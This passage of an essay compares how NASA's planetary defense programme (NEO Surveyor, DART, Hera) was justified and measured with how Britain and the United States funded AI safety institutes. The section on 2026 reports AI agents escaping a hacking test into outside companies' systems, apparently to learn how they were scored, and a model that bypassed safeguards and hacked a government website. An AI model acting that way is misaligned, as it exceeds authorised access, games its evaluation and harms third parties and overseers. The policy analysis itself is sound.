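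The auditors also warned that funding would drop once NEO Surveyor was finished. NASA projected that the planetary defense budget would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028. Some drop is normal once a spacecraft is built, and $81 million would still be more than twenty times the 2008 budget, but the auditors were concerned that NASA had no mission to follow NEO Surveyor. Managers wanted a detailed plan before they would promise money, and the planetary defense office could hardly write one without knowing how much money to expect. The auditors recommended stable funding for NEO Surveyor, a long-term plan and a better structure for the office. NASA agreed fully or in part with all six recommendations.

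### The budget disputes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's budget for 2026 by 24 percent and its science budget by 47 percent. It asked for $304.2 million for planetary defense, slightly more than the $296.7 million in 2024, but about a third less for planetary science as a whole. Within planetary defense, it wanted more for NEO Surveyor and less for everything else. It also proposed cancelling OSIRIS-APEX, a mission that would use an existing spacecraft to study the asteroid Apophis after its close pass of Earth in 2029.

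A House committee held its hearing on planetary defense that month, before NASA had released these details. George Whitesides, a California Democrat who had worked in NASA's leadership, thought it reasonable to ask whether the agency should spend more on asteroids, given the risk of catastrophe. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder to track dangerous asteroids* reported that Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, answered most questions about the cuts by saying she had to wait for the full budget.

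Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. It gave NASA $24.44 billion, including $7.25 billion for science, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026). The House passed the bill 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. Jack Kiraly, the Planetary Society's director of government relations, credited the group's supporters. But the bill funded all of NASA and two other groups of departments, so the votes are weak evidence of what members thought of planetary defense.

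In April 2026, the administration proposed nearly the same cuts for 2027, including 46 percent from science. In *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, Dreier (2026) counted 53 science missions that the proposal would probably end. The proposal kept funding for NEO Surveyor, the Roman Space Telescope, and Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan. Dreier pointed out that earlier administrations had started all three, that they were at the most expensive stage of construction, and that they were due to launch within about two years. Roman and Dragonfly have nothing to do with protecting Earth, so NEO Surveyor probably kept its funding more because it was nearly complete than because of the danger from asteroids.

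In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor. AGU (2026), an association of Earth and space scientists, reported that the money was meant to keep the launch on schedule. The committee also set aside $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* (2026). It kept NASA's total at $24.4 billion but gave science $1.3 billion less than in 2026. In November a Senate subcommittee proposed slight increases for both, to $24.9 billion in all and $7.43 billion for science, according to *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026).

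Neither chamber had passed its bill by mid-November, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December. In *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), the Planetary Society expected the new Congress that takes office in January 2027 to make the final decision.

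## DART and the case for testing a deflection

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART (the Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. NASA wanted to measure how much the collision would change the orbit of Dimorphos, because a government might one day need to deflect a dangerous asteroid in the same way.

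The mission cost about $325 million, including the launch. Without adjusting for inflation, that is within the range the 2003 team gave for a complete search system. But DART's value depends on what engineers learned from it, because it did not find any asteroids or remove a threat. Congress may have paid for DART because the Maryland laboratory needed work, but that would not show whether the test was worth the money.

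### What the National Research Council recommended

In its 2010 report, the National Research Council compared four ways of dealing with an asteroid on a collision course:

| Method | Objects it suits | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil defence (shelter and evacuation) | The smallest, and as a backup for the rest | Any |
| Gravity tractor (a spacecraft hovers nearby and its slight gravity pulls the asteroid) | Up to about 100 metres, and a few larger ones | Decades |
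| Kinetic impact (a spacecraft hits the asteroid at high speed) | Most medium-sized objects, up to about 1 km | Years to decades |
| Nuclear explosion | Large objects, or medium-sized ones found late | Years to decades |

The Council wrote that if Congress funded this research generously enough, the first space mission should be a test of kinetic impact. Its main reason was that nobody knew how hard a spacecraft would push. The change in an asteroid's speed is:

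Δv = β × m × U / M

Here m is the spacecraft's mass, U is its speed relative to the asteroid and M is the asteroid's mass. The factor β is 1 if the asteroid simply absorbs the spacecraft, and higher if the impact throws rock back into space, because the recoil adds to the push. The Council expected β to be between 1 and 10, probably 1 or 2 for a very porous asteroid and 5 or more for hard rock.

A range that wide makes planning difficult. With β at 1 and a slow impact, a ten-ton spacecraft arriving ten years ahead could safely divert a porous asteroid only about 180 metres across. With β at 10 and a very fast impact, the same spacecraft could divert a rocky one 700 metres across. A government that assumed too high a value of β would send too few spacecraft.

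The Council also wanted to know whether a spacecraft could hit a small target at high speed, and whether the impact might break the asteroid into dangerous pieces. NASA's Deep Impact probe had already hit a comet, but that comet was 6 kilometres wide, so it was easy to hit and nearly impossible to move.

The recommended test needed two spacecraft. One would arrive early, map the asteroid and stay to measure the effect when the other hit it. The European Space Agency (ESA) had studied such a mission, called Don Quijote, but had not funded it. NASA flew the impactor without the early observer, and ESA's spacecraft Hera arrived four years after the impact.

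Andrew Cheng, of the laboratory that managed DART, sat on the Council's steering committee and later helped lead the mission's science team, so the advice was not entirely independent of the people who carried it out. Still, the argument about β does not depend on who made it, and ESA had studied a similar test before the Council reported.

### Finding an asteroid before deflecting it

No known asteroid of 140 metres or more has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next century, so for now deflection can save lives only from an asteroid that astronomers have yet to find. They have to find it early, because the spacecraft needs time to reach it and the push needs time to take effect.

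Preventing an impact requires both finding the asteroid in time and deflecting it, so the two success rates multiply. If astronomers found 45 percent of dangerous asteroids in time and half of all deflections succeeded, 22.5 percent of impacts would be prevented. Raising the deflection success rate to 90 percent would prevent about 40 percent, and finding 90 percent of the asteroids instead would prevent 45 percent. Doing both would prevent 81 percent.

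NASA set DART's goal in seconds of orbital period, and the Council's case for a test was that engineers would learn from it. Neither gives a number of deaths avoided, but the earlier estimates of the hazard allow a rough calculation. A test is worth the increase it brings in the chance of a successful deflection, multiplied by the losses that successful deflections would prevent. The table uses the earlier assumptions about a completed search and a 3 percent discount rate:

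| Losses included | Present value of preventing them | Increase in the chance of success needed to repay DART |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids too small for a global catastrophe, 2017 estimate | $0.7 billion | 47 percentage points |
| Asteroids too small for a global catastrophe, 2010 estimate | $1.4 billion | 16 percentage points |
| Asteroids of all sizes, 2017 estimate | $8.5 billion | 4 percentage points |

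The second row is in 2003 dollars, and DART cost about $230 million in those dollars. The first two rows most closely match what DART tested, since most asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe are too heavy for a kinetic impactor. By the estimates in those rows, the test had to make a large difference to be worth its cost. At a 7 percent discount rate, the benefit in the first row would be less than DART's cost even if the test had turned certain failure into certain success.

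The third row applies only if the lessons carry over to larger asteroids, for which a nuclear explosion may be the only option. The Council thought they would to some extent, because porous rock absorbs the shock of a spacecraft impact and a nuclear blast in similar ways. If the lessons do carry over, a smaller increase in the chance of success would be enough.

The case for testing a deflection before astronomers find a dangerous asteroid depends on how likely a short warning is. With 40 years of warning, engineers could run a test after the discovery and still have time to act, but with ten years, a test would use up much of the time available. DART hit its target about five years after Congress first funded it. The Council accepted part of the argument for waiting. It thought it unwise to plan for using today's methods more than a few decades ahead, since better ones would replace them,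 but also unwise to leave Earth undefended in the meantime.

### The pass mark and the result

Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to circle Didymos. NASA had decided to count the test as a success if that time changed by at least 73 seconds. In October 2022 it announced a change of 32 minutes, give or take 2, more than 25 times the minimum. Astronomers later refined the figure to about 33 minutes, give or take 1, according to ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid*.

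Astronomers could measure this from Earth because the asteroids' combined light dims when one passes in front of the other. Telescopes in Chile and South Africa recorded the dips, and two groups analysed them separately and got the same answer, SpaceNews reported. Two radar facilities confirmed the result.

Astronomers could measure the deflection within weeks because the target was a small moon. Dimorphos moved around Didymos at only about 17 centimetres a second, and the impact slowed it by about 2.7 millimetres a second (Lea, 2026, *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system*), or 1.6 percent. Slowing a moon tightens its orbit and shortens its period by about three times the percentage change in speed. For Dimorphos, that was nearly 5 percent of 11 hours and 55 minutes, or about 33 minutes. The same change in an asteroid's speed around the Sun would be about one part in ten million,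 and astronomers might need years to detect it.

DART's minimum for success, a 73-second change in the orbit, was easy to beat. The spacecraft weighed about 580 kilograms and hit at 6.1 kilometres a second. If Dimorphos is 2.4 times as dense as water, its mass is about 4.3 billion kilograms. With β at 1, meaning that debris adds no push, the formula gives a change in speed of 0.8 millimetres a second, which would have shortened the orbit by about ten minutes. The Planetary Society's *NASA says DART's asteroid impact was a huge success* quotes NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, giving the same figure for expected success. Ten minutes is about eight times the minimum, so the 73-second requirement mainly tested whether the spacecraft could hit the asteroid and whether astronomers could measure the effect.

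The models' predictions are a better standard. They ranged from a change of a few minutes to one of several tens of minutes, and NASA's head of planetary science, Lori Glaze, said the result was consistent with them but at the upper end. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) calls the change "much greater than predicted", which is more accurate as a comparison with the pass mark than with the models.

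### How much the debris added

The observed change of 2.7 millimetres a second is about 3.3 times what the spacecraft alone would have caused. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues published a more careful estimate of 3.6 times in *Nature*, allowing for the angle at which the debris flew off. By that estimate, the recoil from the debris gave Dimorphos more than twice as much momentum as the spacecraft did.

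The estimate depends on the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured. β ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 across the densities that Cheng and colleagues considered plausible. A heavier asteroid would have needed a harder push to slow down by the same amount, so a higher mass means a higher β. The test narrowed the Council's range of 1 to 10 considerably, but only for one asteroid.

By the Council's rule of thumb, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 15,000 kilometres along its orbit in ten years, enough for a safe miss. DART's push would move a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos about 4,000 kilometres in that time, which is less than the radius of Earth. Deflecting such an asteroid safely with ten years to spare would take about four spacecraft like DART, or one much heavier one.

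### What Hera has found so far

Hera left Earth in October 2024 and reached the asteroids in the autumn of 2026. Its team announced the first results on 25 November. Scientists had debated whether the impact had dug a crater in Dimorphos, changed its shape or left it much as it was. According to IT-Online, the principal investigator, Patrick Michel, said that "the answer turns out to be all three at once". The side that DART struck is now a flattened crater as wide as the asteroid, while the boulder fields elsewhere look as they did in DART's pictures. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the pair.

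These findings matter for planning because the Council had advised sending several impactors in case the first fell short. A second spacecraft arriving soon after the first might have to cross a cloud of boulders and hit an asteroid whose shape and spin had changed. The size of the crater also suggests that engineers should take seriously the risk of breaking up a small asteroid. A half-tonne spacecraft reshaped one whole side of Dimorphos, and a real deflection would need a harder push.

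Hera has not yet measured the asteroid's mass, so β is still uncertain. ESA planned to bring the spacecraft within about 13 kilometres of the asteroids in December and to release two shoebox-sized satellites in January 2027. One of them will use radar to look inside an asteroid for the first time. Germany paid some 130 million euros, or 37 percent of Hera's funding, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). That implies a total of about 350 million euros, roughly what DART cost.

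Even with a precise value for Dimorphos, engineers will not have one for the next asteroid, because asteroids vary so much. The National Research Council described Itokawa as a loose pile of rubble, about 40 percent empty space, Eros as nearly as dense as solid rock but probably full of cracks, and 1986 DA as essentially solid iron. The effect of debris probably also changes with impact speed, and spacecraft might have to hit other asteroids at anywhere from a few to a few tens of kilometres a second. The Council therefore advised sending a spacecraft to study a dangerous asteroid before trying to move it, if time allowed.

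Most asteroids also don't orbit a larger one, so astronomers couldn't use the pair's light to detect a deflection within weeks. After deflecting a threatening asteroid, a government might need a second spacecraft nearby to confirm that the asteroid would miss Earth.

### Sagan and Ostro's objection

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Nature* that a system for deflecting asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids, because it could also push a harmless one towards Earth. Many more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so an attacker would have many chances to misuse the system during the thousands of years that might pass before anyone needed it for defense. Sagan and Ostro supported searching for asteroids but thought a deflection system should not be built until astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth.

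An asteroid a kilometre across hits Earth about once in 700,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 7,000 per century. Their objection is that if a deflection system created a higher chance than that of somebody causing such an impact, people would be safer without it. Astronomers have since found about 95 percent of these asteroids, and none is on course to hit in the next century. The natural chance from the rest is roughly 1 in 140,000 per century. The search has therefore strengthened the objection for the largest asteroids, because there is less natural danger left for a deflection system to prevent.

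Supporters of deflection can reply that aiming an asteroid at a target is much harder than making it miss Earth. A defender can push it forwards or backwards along its orbit, and in most cases pushing too hard does no harm. An attacker trying to destroy a particular city would have to control where and when the asteroid hit, using a push whose strength is uncertain by a factor of two or more. But this reply does not cover the worst case, because an asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe would do so wherever it hit.

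They can also reply that any state able to divert an asteroid could attack more easily in other ways. Nuclear missiles arrive within an hour, whereas an asteroid might take years, and astronomers around the world could see that its orbit had changed. Other countries would have time to push it back, if they had the means. This reply works well for a government that wants to win a war, but less well for a leader who does not care about surviving.

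A stronger reply to Sagan and Ostro is that a kinetic impact gives an asteroid only a small push. A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density would be about 290 times as heavy as Dimorphos, and moving it 15,000 kilometres in ten years would take more than a thousand spacecraft like DART. Their objection is much more serious for nuclear explosives, which were the leading proposal when they wrote. A small push could still be dangerous for some asteroids, probably fewer than 10 percent, that can pass through a keyhole, a narrow region near Earth where the planet's gravity bends their path enough to cause a collision on a later visit.

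A deflection could also accidentally turn a near miss into an impact, because a government might have to act years ahead, while astronomers were still unsure whether the asteroid would hit. The Council cited the maxim "First, do no harm" and recommended checking the result of any deflection. DART avoided this danger because it changed the orbit of Dimorphos around Didymos and barely affected the pair's path around the Sun.

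Ostro died in 2008, and the Council dedicated its 2010 report to him, although the report recommended the kind of test that he and Sagan had wanted to postpone. NASA carried out the test but has not built a standing defense. Most of its planetary defense money now pays for a telescope to search for asteroids, which is close to the order Sagan and Ostro preferred. NASA and ESA have made the test's results public, but these show how to give a small asteroid a slight push, which is useful to a defender with years of warning and of little use to an attacker.

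## How governments justified funding AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States started their AI safety institutes without the kind of estimate that NASA had for asteroids. In April 2023 the British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in November it turned the Taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute. The American institute opened the same week to help carry out President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI.

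Four documents from those weeks contain most of the official reasons. The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) reviews what the most capable general-purpose models might do by 2030. It draws on consultations with more than 50 experts and carries a note that it is not government policy. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union set out what they agreed about the risks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is the British institute's founding paper. The closest American equivalent is the executive order, which does not mention an institute, but the Commerce Department created one to do its share of the order's work.

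The table shows whether each document has the figures that shaped the debate about asteroids:

| Document | Chance of catastrophe | Death toll | Benefits compared with costs | Measurable target | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future risks of frontier AI* | "Highly unlikely", in many experts' view | None | None | None | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | None | None | None | None | None |
| *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* | None | None | None | None | Funding to 2030, with a condition |
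| Executive Order 14110 | None | None | None | Deadlines for guidelines and reports | None |

The most specific forecasts in these documents are about dates. Experts told the Government Office for Science that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches people at most mental tasks, might arrive any time from 2025 to 2070, or never.

### The sentences used in place of numbers

In the best-known sentence, the Government Office for Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if people misused it, failed to control it or built it with the wrong goals. It added that many experts "see this as highly unlikely." Later in the paper, it wrote that many experts considered the likelihood very low, with few plausible ways for it to happen. The Independent's *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*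 quoted the "highly unlikely" qualification without the word "highly".

Other official statements that month were just as guarded. *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the government's main discussion paper, which calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said people should not lose sleep over it.

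The sentence about insufficient evidence is a weak reason to spend money by itself, because the same is true of many imaginable disasters. It justifies spending only when the possible loss is enormous, and the House science committee argued the same way about asteroids in 1990. The committee's claim was firmer, though, because astronomers agreed that large asteroids hit Earth from time to time, while the experts whom the British office consulted disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe could happen at all.

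The office called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and instead wrote five scenarios for 2030, without assigning probabilities to them. It deliberately left out largely benign futures because most of its experts thought governments would need to act. The scenarios suit their intended purpose of testing policies, but they cannot replace an expected value, which must include harmless outcomes as well as bad ones.

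The founding paper relies mostly on other reasons. According to the department, companies were testing their own systems and nobody outside could check the results. Only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some dangers to national security. Ministers also needed to understand the technology better before they could write good rules for it. These are all reasons to investigate, and someone could accept them while still thinking a catastrophe very improbable. They are little help in deciding whether to spend £10 million or £1 billion on the investigation.

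The department gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The paper also mentions harm AI had already done, such as chatbots that encouraged harmful actions or gave biased advice. The department appealed to national interest too. It wanted Britain to be a global hub for safety research, expected more people to adopt AI if it was safer, and pointed out that no other country was spending as much on AI safety. In Dreier's terms, the British paper offered officials a solution to problems they already had.

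The countries at Bletchley agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that their abilities were "not fully understood" and so hard to predict. This lack of knowledge is itself an argument for spending. Asteroid surveys are also meant to fill gaps in knowledge, but the astronomers who proposed one could say roughly how many objects they expected to find.

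Executive Order 14110 opens with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". It defines a class of powerful models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as models that help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. Companies had to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As with the 140-metre limit for asteroids, officials used something measurable to decide which cases deserved attention. But the NASA team had chosen 140 metres by calculating how much of the risk came from asteroids of each size. The computing limit was somewhat above the largest training runs known at the time, and nobody had calculated how much danger lay on either side of it.

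### What the institutes received

The sums below are not exactly comparable, because American and British financial years differ and the British figures cover different kinds of commitment.

| Year | NASA planetary defense | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $137.8 million | £100 million, initial sum for the Taskforce | – |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | Taskforce's yearly funding continued | Up to $10 million |
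| 2025 | No breakdown | About £66 million a year | Nearly $50 million requested |
| 2026 | $304.2 million (request) | Extra £120 million announced | Probably about $10 million |

The initial £100 million was worth roughly $125 million, close to NASA's planetary defense budget for 2023, but it was not an annual budget. Not all of it went to safety research, because the Taskforce also had to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI industry. The department kept both of those jobs when the institute split off.

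In the institute's founding paper, the government promised to continue the Taskforce's funding at its 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much. NASA has never had such a long commitment for planetary defense, because Congress appropriates money one year at a time. The department did not explain how the institute would show the need, so a later government could read the condition strictly or ignore it.

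In the United States, Congress let the standards agency NIST spend up to $10 million on its AI safety institute in 2024. The Biden administration asked for nearly $50 million for 2025, but Congress passed a full-year stopgap law instead. NASA's 2024 asteroid budget was almost thirty times the institute's $10 million, but most of it was for building a space telescope, and an institute that tests software has no such expense. The $41 million that NASA spent on searching, tracking and everything else is a fairer comparison, and it was still about four times the institute's limit.

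By 1992, asteroid impacts were estimated to kill about a thousand people a year on average, but six years later NASA was still spending only $3 million a year on searching for asteroids. Britain committed £100 million to AI within months of ChatGPT's release, without any such estimate. Public interest in a new product and a prime minister who wanted to host a summit probably did more to get the British institute funded than any estimate could have. The American institute got far less money although the same evidence was available, which also suggests that politics mattered more than the assessment of risk.

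### The move towards national security

Both governments changed their stated reasons in 2025. When Britain renamed its institute in February, ministers said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the department had made societal harms, including bias and effects on democracy, one of the institute's four testing priorities. In a February 2025 statement, a minister warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said, "We do not yet know the full extent of these risks" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

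President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute and told it to assess foreign AI systems and focus on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" is a higher standard of evidence than the British phrase about being unable to rule something out. Laboratories can test a weapon recipe or a software attack, but a future loss of control is much harder to demonstrate in advance.

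Governments fund armies and intelligence agencies every year without publishing how many deaths they expect each one to prevent, and few people ask them to. An AI safety institute justified on national security grounds can be judged the same way, so the lack of such estimates is less awkward. This helps its budget, but it also makes planetary defense less relevant as a precedent, because the institute no longer needs it to justify its funding.

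Officials continued to consider the risk of losing control of AI. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, included autonomous AI systems that evade human control among "potential future risks" in his annual speech on threats. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the danger of hype. The House of Lords Library, which quotes the speech, described the likelihood and impact of such a loss of control as uncertain.

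### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

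When the Government Office for Science wrote its paper in 2023, the best-known agent program often got stuck in a loop. In one of the office's five scenarios, agents of the late 2020s seized other people's data and computing power to finish a task. The incidents of 2026 were broadly similar, except that they came from the laboratories of leading companies rather than from freely available software.

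Governments could now cite actual incidents as well as possible ones, as the British government did in its October 2026 Budget. The Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit "to investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That unit would have been hard to justify before any such incident had happened. The Budget also gave the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million (roughly $160 million). If spread over three years, this would add £40 million a year, more than half of the institute's earlier budget.

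Dreier's test of what caused the asteroid budget to grow is also useful here. The government announced the package on 24 October. Two days earlier, organisations around the world had shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. That was too late to have caused the new spending, just as the Chelyabinsk airburst came too late to cause NASA's request for 2014. The incidents in July and September came early enough to have had an effect, but the official reason was economic. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argued that the country would gain from AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses could withstand new threats. The package also funded chip design and help for British AI companies, so safety was one of several aims.

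By the end of November, ministers had more evidence to cite. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is more cautious. It bases the claim on the speed and nature of the attack and adds that investigations were continuing. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

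These events are evidence of two different dangers. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, AI systems went where nobody had authorised them to go. In the attack on the department, if the suspicion is right, people used AI to do something that criminals already did without it. A rise in such attacks is weak evidence about whether humans could lose control of AI. The November count may also have risen partly because the PHP flaws gave attackers many new openings, and because victims were looking harder for signs of AI.

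The incidents with agents are more directly relevant to the 2023 argument, but only to part of it. The Government Office for Science reasoned that for AI to pose an existential risk, it would have to gain control over systems with significant impacts, such as weapons or finance, and defeat people's efforts to stop it. The agents gained access to outside computers, but they did not gain control of anything on that scale, and OpenAI contained them. None of the incidents caused mass deaths, so step 5 of the argument from precedent still holds.

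The British institute could also cite measurements. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These figures are the closest AI equivalent of astronomers' asteroid counts, because other people can repeat the tests and challenge the results. But they measure what AI can do, and estimating deaths from them would require further steps that nobody has agreed on.

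### The two institutes at the end of 2026

On 29 November the British institute's two directors wrote to Burnham, who asked them to publish the letter. It appeared the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read out their conclusion. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

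The directors' statement is stronger than the 2023 paper, which said that officials could not rule out an existential threat. The directors said what they thought could happen if nothing changed, and that companies were bringing it closer by using AI to build their next models. But the passages that Burnham and the newspaper quoted still give no probability. "Could advance faster" is compatible with a chance of 5 percent or 80 percent, and those chances might call for very different budgets.

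Burnham gave the institute more to do, including publishing details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI that year. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to his office, the Budget had provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. Only part of this money is for the institute.

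The institute's legal position has changed less than its prominence. The founding paper specified that it was not a regulator, and Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering to evaluate their models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew. Its place in government is not entirely clear, because the government website places it in the Cabinet Office, while its own website describes it as part of the science department.

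The American institute has a smaller budget and a narrower task. Under the 2025 instructions, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for security risks through voluntary agreements with companies and compares American systems with foreign ones. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, judging them less capable and less secure than American ones. The instructions gave it no power to stop a company releasing a model. Like NASA, it depends on annual appropriations, but auditors have no law like the 2005 Act to hold the government to.

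### How each programme can tell whether it has succeeded

In 2005 Congress ordered how complete NASA's asteroid survey should be, so the public knows how far the programme has fallen short. NASA also set the minimum result that would count as success for DART before the impact, so anyone could see whether the mission had achieved it.

The British institute has nothing like this. According to its founding paper, its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, it will not declare any system safe, and it is not responsible for release decisions. This caution is reasonable. The department recognised that tests might not find the limits of what a system can do, and a government certificate of safety could falsely reassure people.

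Officials have reported what the institute and its predecessor did. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, in 2023, counted 11 partner organisations and described its help in setting up a supercomputer. A year after the summit, the AI Safety Institute summed up its approach as "let's measure that risk" and listed its evaluations, its research and its work with other countries. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives the purposes of a later report as building trust, promoting openness and informing policy. These may all be valuable, but like the number of telescopes NASA uses or papers its astronomers write, they don't measure results. Because astronomers counted their discoveries, the Inspector General could show that NASA's larger budget had not yet sped up the search. An auditor would find it much harder to notice if extra money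 brought the AI institute no better results.

One could judge the institute by its original mission to minimise surprise, and by that measure its record is mixed. Burnham said in November 2026 that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected", which sounds like a surprise. But the institute had measured the acceleration and warned him about it, as an early warning system should. A fair test would require the institute to publish forecasts that people could later compare with what happened.

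An AI safety institute could also publish the share of major new models that it tested before release. This would be the closest equivalent to the completeness of an asteroid survey, since companies announce their major models and the total is known. It would also show whether voluntary cooperation was working. But the result would not last as long as a catalogue of orbits, because a test may be out of date once the company updates the model or releases a stronger one. Asteroid surveys also have fewer objects left to find over time, while companies keep making new models.

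The institute could set a pass mark for safeguards, like DART's. Before a test, it would state how long a safeguard has to withstand skilled attackers, and then report whether it did. This would fit the institute's present mission, which includes developing and testing ways to reduce risks. A failure would count against the safeguard, not the institute, just as DART would have been worth flying even if the asteroid had barely moved.

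## Why asteroid risk has an accepted estimate and AI risk does not

The British institute can measure what AI systems do, but nobody has an agreed method for turning those measurements into expected deaths. NASA has had such a method for asteroids since 2003, although it had no record of mass deaths to work from either. The lack of a past disaster therefore cannot explain the difference. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor traced the difference to the kinds of evidence behind a probability. Both are computer scientists at Princeton University who oppose restrictions on AI development that are motivated by fears of human extinction.

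### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who are called a reference class. Two insurers with different records might disagree by 20 percent, which is close enough to set a premium. The second is to use a theory. Someone who knows that a die is fair can calculate the chance of two sixes without rolling it. The third is to use personal judgement, which requires the sceptic to trust the forecaster.

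Scientists can estimate asteroid risk from both past cases and theory. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people have observed thousands of small impacts, so scientists can work out how frequency falls with size and extend the pattern to large impacts that nobody has seen. Physics and data from nuclear tests suggest how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

NASA's studies base their estimates of asteroid risk on a count of near-Earth asteroids. Astronomers have already found about 95 percent of those larger than a kilometre, so NASA hardly needs to extrapolate from small impacts.

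Nothing similar exists for human extinction caused by AI. Researchers have proposed reference classes such as extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Theory does not help much either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much weaker than the ones in the asteroid calculation. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system, so forecasters have to rely on judgement.

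Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about governments that use such forecasts to justify costly restrictions, such as limits on releasing models that anyone can download and modify. They argued that a government should be able to explain its decision to the people it disadvantages. They did not object to forecasting as research, and they favoured policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Their argument therefore applies less strongly to a public body that tests AI systems than to a ban on building them. One reader commented under the essay that the risk could also turn out to be high, so policies should help in that case too. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor had confidently claimed that restricting development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast based on judgement.

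### The 2022 forecasts

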